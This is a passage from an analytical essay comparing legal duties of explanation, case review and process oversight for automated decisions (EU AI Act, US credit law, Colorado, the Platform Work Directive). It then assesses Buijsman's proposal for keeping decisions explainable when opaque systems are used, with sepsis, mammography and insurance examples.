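Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 113, which sets the Act's starting dates and keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date. The postponement to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also gives 2 August as the start for provisions that legislators did not postpone.

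A lender could still argue that no system listed in Annex III is legally high-risk until December 2027, because Article 6, which classifies those systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 by name if they had wanted to.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Article 111, taken literally, would for now exempt every lending system in use today from Article 86. For high-risk systems on the market before the postponed date of December 2027, the amended article applies the Act to operators, including deployers, only if the systems later undergo significant design changes. Deployers of systems intended for public authorities would have until August 2030 to comply.

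But if nobody can use Article 86 yet, its starting date of August 2026 has no effect. A court might avoid that result by deciding that Article 111 delays only the duties that legislators postponed. Until a court rules, an applicant can cite Article 86 but can't be sure it applies.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a set of rules called Regulation B have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The duty applies whether a person, a formula or an opaque model made the decision. The lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal, and must either include the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

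The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. According to the official commentary on the rules, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help. Employees at Earnest allegedly picked substitute reasons from a menu, which would not have met this standard. The rules make no exception for models that are too complex to explain.

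However, the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her. A letter that lists "income" and "missed payments" could be enough, even if it leaves out how many payments she missed, the points and the cutoff. CK could expect more under the European judgment.

The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the main reasons. They can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the imaginary lender has these figures:

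| | The applicant | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from income | 60 | 64 | 90 |
| Points from missed payments | −20 | −13 | −8 |

The applicant lost 4 points on income and 7 on missed payments compared with people who just qualified, so missed payments come first, but income comes first if she is compared with all applicants, because she then lost 30 points on income and 12 on missed payments. Choosing the comparison group is the same problem as choosing a baseline for Shapley values. A lender using only two factors would probably list both, but if there were fifty, the choice of group could determine whether she is told about the missed payments.

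A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, makes up for some of this. A lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it and disclose any credit score it used. It must also tell her that she has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and that she can dispute any errors. This notice may help her more than the list of reasons, because she can use it to find the false record even if the lender cites only her income.

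### Colorado's change of approach

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI systems that would have required organisations to assess and manage the risk of discrimination, and to give people reasons for decisions that went against them. The law never took effect. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which keeps case review and a form of explanation but drops the duties to assess and manage that risk, which were much of the process oversight the state had planned.

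The new law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the company x.AI could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date on 20 November.

The law applies when software "materially influences" an important decision, even if a person makes it. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's part in it in plain language. It must also tell them how to find out which kinds of data it used and where the data came from. They can then ask how to correct their data and request a human review, which the organisation must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

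Colorado also sets demanding conditions for the reviewer, who must have the training to do the review and the authority to change the decision. She must consider available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the software's output. She also needs enough information to understand the main factors behind that output, so human review in effect includes an explanation to the reviewer. A loan officer who saw only a score of 40 would not have enough information. She might even need to check the records behind the missed payments, if the lender can get them, to meet the requirement for primary evidence.

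The law doesn't clearly require the organisation to give the person reasons for the result. The state attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a first draft published in August, would require an organisation to state the main reasons specifically and accurately. An organisation that couldn't explain them would be in breach, so an employer could use an opaque system only if it had a reliable way to identify the reasons for each rejection.

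The August draft would also require organisations to name each source of data on request, including the original source of anything they obtained through a data broker. The loan applicant could use this to trace the false record. But the draft would let lenders use their federal notices to give the reasons for a decision, as long as they added the information on data sources and consumer rights.

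The department revised the draft in October, and the final rules may differ again. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that parts of the revised draft still went beyond the law. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties begin. So far the attorney general has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt.

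Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and until 2030 an organisation will often get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, by contrast, lets applicants sue the lender themselves.

### Platform work, where one law requires both

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 makes process oversight and explanation separate duties for companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery and taxi services. Suppose an app recommends suspending a courier because it recorded another courier's failed deliveries under her name, and also recommends suspending couriers of one nationality more often than others for the same conduct. These are the same two faults as in the loan example, and the directive has a remedy for each.

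To identify patterns across decisions, Article 10 requires the company to evaluate at least every two years how its automated systems affect the people who work through it, including whether they receive equal treatment. Workers' representatives must be involved. If the company finds a high risk of discrimination, it must take steps such as changing the system or stopping its use. The people responsible for oversight must have the competence and authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal for doing so, which addresses the EDPS's concern that reviewers may be afraid to use their authority.

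Two years is a long time to leave an unfair system running. The directive also doesn't specify how to measure unequal treatment, so a company, like a lender, could examine too few cases to detect a real difference.

Article 11 gives the individual courier a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. Like Article 86 of the AI Act, it covers decisions in which a person took part. The company must also give her someone to discuss the facts and reasons with. Only a human may decide to suspend her account, and the company must give her written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. She can then request a review, and the company has two weeks to reply. She would have a good chance of discovering that the failed deliveries were not hers.

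The two duties also support each other, because one courier's complaint can lead to a correction that protects others. If the review shows that the decision violated her rights, the company must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her. It must also prevent similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the courier can still use her rights under the GDPR, which applies without national legislation.

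### The main laws compared

California and Canada also require explanations. From January 2027, Californians will be able to ask a business about the logic of an automated system and how the business used the output to decide about them. Canadian federal departments must give people a meaningful explanation of how and why they reached a decision. The brackets in the table show who is owed each duty or who supervises it.

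| Law | Process oversight | Case review | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Impact assessment for high-risk uses of data (regulator) | After a solely automated decision (decision subject) | After a solely automated decision, on request (decision subject) |
| EU AI Act | Testing, monitoring and trained overseers for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest (regulator) | Overseers must be able to override outputs, but there is no general right to a review | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request (decision subject) |
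| UK data protection law | Impact assessment for high-risk uses of data (regulator) | If no person was meaningfully involved (decision subject) | Information about the decision, if no person was meaningfully involved (decision subject) |
| California's regulations | Risk assessment (regulator) | An appeal, which a business can offer instead of an opt-out (decision subject) | The system's logic and how the business used its output, on request (decision subject) |
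| Canada's directive | Bias tests, monitoring and a published impact assessment (the government and the public) | A way to challenge any decision, and a human decision-maker at higher impact levels (decision subject) | How and why the department decided (decision subject) |
| US credit law | No general duty to test a system | Investigation of disputed records, but not of the refusal itself (decision subject) | Specific main reasons (decision subject) |
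| Colorado's law, from January 2027 | Record-keeping only (attorney general) | Where commercially reasonable (decision subject) | The software's role, and main reasons if the final rules keep them (decision subject) |
| Platform Work Directive | Evaluation at least every two years (workers' representatives, and workers and authorities on request) | On request (decision subject) | On request, with written reasons for serious decisions (decision subject) |

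A person who is refused a loan can usually demand an explanation, but must rely on a regulator to examine the lender's error rates. Couriers are in a stronger position under the Platform Work Directive, because they can ask for the results of the company's evaluation of its automated decisions as well as the reasons for their own suspension. Couriers who suspect discrimination could compare the two, provided the evaluation measured the kind of discrimination they suspect.

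## Using an opaque system so that people can still explain the decision

A lender that uses an opaque model may owe an applicant reasons that the lender cannot give. It could replace the model with a simpler one or change how it uses the model. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that an opaque system can help with important decisions as long as the people making those decisions can explain them without referring to the system's output.

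### Why the decision matters more than the output

Buijsman argues that even people who care only about results have reason to want explanations from an accurate system. On their view, a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough, as a good system of criminal trials does even though courts sometimes convict the innocent. Buijsman points out that accurate outputs don't guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually makes the decision after seeing the output, and people often follow wrong outputs and reject right ones. In one experiment Buijsman cites, people who saw only a chatbot's answers relied on it more than people who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it after its answers got worse.

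Applicants contesting a refusal and developers repairing a system also need to know the reasons for a decision so that they can correct mistakes. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, anyone could guess that the shape and colour had misled it. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose. Buijsman admits that developers may not be able to repair an error even after diagnosing it, since they can often do little except retrain the system on different data.

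So even people who care only about results should want explanations, but current methods rarely provide good ones. People who see feature weights or counterfactuals are generally no better at predicting what a system will do next, which suggests to Buijsman that they haven't understood it. If so, the disappointing experiments leave open whether real understanding would help. Buijsman argues that it would, partly on the grounds that people wouldn't work so hard to explain important decisions to each other if it achieved nothing.

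That is the weakest step in the argument, but the practical conclusion doesn't depend on it. If people are bad at accepting or rejecting opaque outputs, organisations have a reason to stop asking them to do so, whether or not better explanations would help. Buijsman therefore advises against systems whose output is much the same as the final decision, such as a recommendation to refuse a loan. He concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite all these problems, someone who cares only about results has no reason to reject it. Only the arguments from self-advocacy, autonomy and legitimacy would still count against it.

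Buijsman gives three examples of systems in a suitable role. The original designs fit the proposal less neatly than Buijsman's summaries suggest.

### Sepsis: suggesting which tests to run

Doctors often have to treat sepsis before they can confirm it, because a patient may die within hours and the standard blood culture takes at least eight. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed six clinicians at one hospital who ignored the sepsis risk score that their software already produced. One doctor said that anyone who followed the score in the emergency department would usually be three to four hours behind.

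The researchers built a prototype, SepsisLab, that suggests which missing laboratory tests would most reduce its own uncertainty. It first estimates the probability p that the patient will have sepsis in four hours, then calculates

e = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This number is highest when p is 50% and falls towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. If it is above a set limit, the system recommends more tests. To rank these tests, it fills in the missing results with many plausible values and measures how widely its predictions spread, which gives U. For each missing test i, it tries 500 possible results and averages the spread that would remain, which gives Uᵢ. The most useful test has the largest U − Uᵢ. For example, if the predictions now spread by 20 percentage points, and a lactate result would reduce this to 8 on average and a white blood cell count to 15, lactate ranks first.

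On past hospital records, the model without any laboratory results had a 79% chance of ranking a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't. With 9.6% of the results, chosen by this method, the chance was 89%, and with all of them it was 90%. A few well-chosen tests therefore gave the model nearly all the information it could use. The same six clinicians tried the prototype on ten patients' records and liked it, but Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the clinicians' diagnoses were or any effect on patients.

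The prototype also displays a sepsis risk score for the present and for four hours ahead, although Buijsman presents the system as an alternative to predicting that risk. All six clinicians liked the forecast. A doctor could base her diagnosis on the score and then cite the laboratory results as her reason. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) argues that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. This doctor could likewise justify her diagnosis, but her account of how she reached it would be false. The hospital could prevent this by hiding the score until she had recorded her diagnosis, but that would mean giving up a feature the clinicians wanted.

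With the score hidden, she could explain the diagnosis from tests she understands. The hospital would still need to find out whether the suggestions lead to earlier and more accurate diagnoses, and whether they work equally well for different groups of patients. It should also check that doctors can still choose tests on their own, a skill Buijsman assumes they will keep.

### Breast screening: two separate readings

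In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram without knowing each other's verdict. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, added an AI system as a third independent reader for 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If any of the three saw something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what different combinations of readers would have found:

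| First readers | Women flagged for discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the system | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The system alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the system | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the system flagged 21% more women than two radiologists did, but the discussions led to 4% fewer recalls and 11 more detected cancers. The hospital has since replaced one of its two first readers with the system, according to Imaging Technology News (2024).

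Buijsman writes that a flag from either reader sent a woman straight to further tests. This leaves out the discussion after the independent first readings, in which the radiologists saw the system's score and its outline of the suspicious area before deciding whom to recall. According to a later analysis of the trial, reported in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the system and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Of the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the system had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist. That works out at about 10 cancers per 1,000 flags from the system alone and 5 per 1,000 from one radiologist alone.

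The radiologists may therefore have trusted the system too little. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists leaned towards dismissing its flags because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing. The radiologists may also have been good at picking out the few flags that were correct, and the researchers planned to check how many of the women whose flags were dismissed later developed cancer.

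The radiologists in the discussion can explain why they recalled a woman, and a pathologist can explain the diagnosis. If nobody flagged her, at least one radiologist has looked at her images and can say that they showed nothing suspicious. If the system had worked alone, about 94% of the women would have received an all-clear without any doctor seeing their mammograms. But the system alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with 47% fewer recalls. Someone who cares only about results might well prefer it, and Buijsman concedes that they would need some other kind of reason to keep the radiologist.

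Keeping the radiologist doesn't remove the need for process oversight. The researchers had set the system's threshold on older images, aiming to find 2% more cancers, and the gain was more than twice that. They also excluded 2,763 women with breast implants because nobody had validated the system for them. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers tried Google's system at 12 British screening sites, the new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold. A radiologist reading one mammogram at a time would have little chance of noticing such a shift.

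### Insurance: automating only the approvals

The insurance example comes from research on what automation specialists call the control problem, which is that people who supervise a system that is usually right tend to stop checking it. The danger is greatest when a system is reliable enough for people to stop checking but still makes harmful mistakes. People stay alert when a system is poor, and their inattention does little harm when it is nearly perfect. Experts are as vulnerable as beginners, and training helps little. One remedy is to divide the task so that people do some parts themselves and machines do the parts they are better at.

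New Zealand's public accident insurer, ACC, planned a division of this kind in 2018. It receives about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. Under the plan, software first checks that a claim is complete, then looks for words that match a known type of accident, such as a fall. A model based on 12 million past claims then estimates how likely it is that ACC should accept the claim. If the estimate is high enough, the software approves the claim. If not, a second model rates the claim's complexity, and the software approves it if it is simple. The software cannot decline claims, so it sends the rest to staff, including any that fail the earlier checks.

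That limit means no claimant loses cover because of an opaque output. Buijsman adds that employees assess the remaining claims without help from AI, so whoever declines one can explain why. The automatic approvals depend on the system's reliability, so the insurer has to keep checking samples of them. It should also monitor which claims go to employees. If employees used to unfairly decline claims for some kinds of injury, a model trained on their decisions may refer those claims more often.

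The imaginary lender could copy this design by approving everyone who scores 50 or more and passing the other files to a loan officer without their scores. The officer might refuse the applicant because her file shows two missed payments. The refusal would still be wrong, since one of those missed payments is a stranger's, but the officer could tell the applicant the true reason for it, and she could recognise the mistake.

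### Influence before the decision

Under all these designs, the system still influences what people look at. SepsisLab ranks tests by how much information they would add about sepsis, so its list could distract a doctor whose patient has something else. When asked about the suggestions, one clinician answered, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs." A doctor distracted in this way could explain her diagnosis from the results she had, but might never learn which missing result would have changed it.

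A larger Swedish trial, MASAI, used a system's score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, images that scored from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two. The system also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University, so the radiologists weren't reading independently. Suppose a woman scores 9 and her radiologist overlooks a tumour. The radiologist can say what they saw, but only the score explains why nobody else looked. Staffing can also affect which cases get another look. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, a screening service used AI to request extra reviews, then raised the threshold to suit its workload, and the share of cases flagged fell from 11.2% in a pilot to 7.4%.

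The best reply is that somebody always has to choose where to direct attention, and people can test that choice across many cases. MASAI tested one such choice with 105,934 women. Cancers that appeared between screenings affected 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the group with ordinary double reading, according to HealthDay (2026). The difference is only about 11 cancers and could be chance, but the result is good evidence that the system's allocation did not make screening worse. A hospital can publish the rule and these results, and have a second radiologist read a random sample of low-scoring images. A doctor can write down the tests she would order before she sees SepsisLab's list. These measures justify the selection in general, but the woman who scored 9 would still have no explanation of her score, so Buijsman's proposal leaves part of her complaint unanswered.

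### What a referral reveals

If software approves all the easy claims, an employee who receives a claim knows it wasn't easy, even if the score is hidden. Suppose ACC's software approves 90% of the 2 million claims and the overall acceptance rate remains 96%. Staff would then receive 200,000 claims and decline 80,000 of them, or 40%. An employee who expects to decline 40% of claims may read an ambiguous one less generously than if she expected to decline 4%. She may also count the same facts twice, first because they led to the referral and again when she reads them in the file.

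Buijsman answers that the company can present these claims as complicated ones that need human attention. This is partly true of ACC, where someone with several severe injuries is likely to be referred. But the claims that fail both models also have a lower estimated chance of acceptance, and experienced staff would probably notice this.

A better answer is to mix in some claims that the software would have approved, without telling staff which they are. Adding 20,000 would let the insurer measure how often staff decline claims that look straightforward. It would hardly disguise the other claims, though, because the share that staff decline would fall only from 40% to about 36%. To lower that share to 20%, the insurer would have to add 200,000 claims, which would double the staff's work.

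### Faster approval for some

Automatic approval can also be unfair to people who don't get it. The imaginary lender's formula refused 5% of creditworthy applicants in group A (300 people) and 15% in group B (225 people). Under the new design, an officer reviews these applications instead, so creditworthy people in group B are three times as likely to have to wait. If she wrongly refuses one in five from each group, the lender turns away 60 people in group A (1%) and 45 in group B (3%). That is far fewer than before, but creditworthy people in group B are still three times as likely to be wrongly refused, even though the officer treats both groups alike.

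This design need not make anyone wait longer than before. ACC's staff used to process every claim by hand, and once software handles the simple ones, they have more time for the rest. The insurer or lender can set a deadline for human reviews and compare waiting times and refusals between groups. If a bad rule or bad records cause any gap, the insurer or lender should correct them instead of relying on reviewers to compensate.

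Buijsman also assumes that people don't need to contest an approval. That is reasonable for an insurance payment, but an automatically approved loan can leave someone with debts they can't repay. A lender would therefore need to check what happens to the people it approves as carefully as it reviews refusals.

### When no separate judgment is possible

Buijsman's proposal works best when a person has evidence of her own, such as a mammogram or a description of an accident. A loan officer has much less evidence when she predicts whether somebody will repay in three years. Suppose the formula predicts correctly for 90 of every 100 applicants who score below 50, and the officer, without the score, would predict correctly for 80. If the lender relied on her judgment instead, it would make ten more mistakes per 100 of these applicants, but she could explain the decisions.

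Lenders can often avoid this trade by using a model that people can read. The imaginary lender doesn't need to hide its score, because the officer can explain the whole formula and then check the records behind it. In some emergencies, there is no time for a separate judgment, and no readable model works as well as an opaque one. If the opaque system gets better results there, Buijsman's concession applies. Nobody could then explain the individual decision, but the hospital could still explain why it relies on the system and show patients how often it has been wrong.
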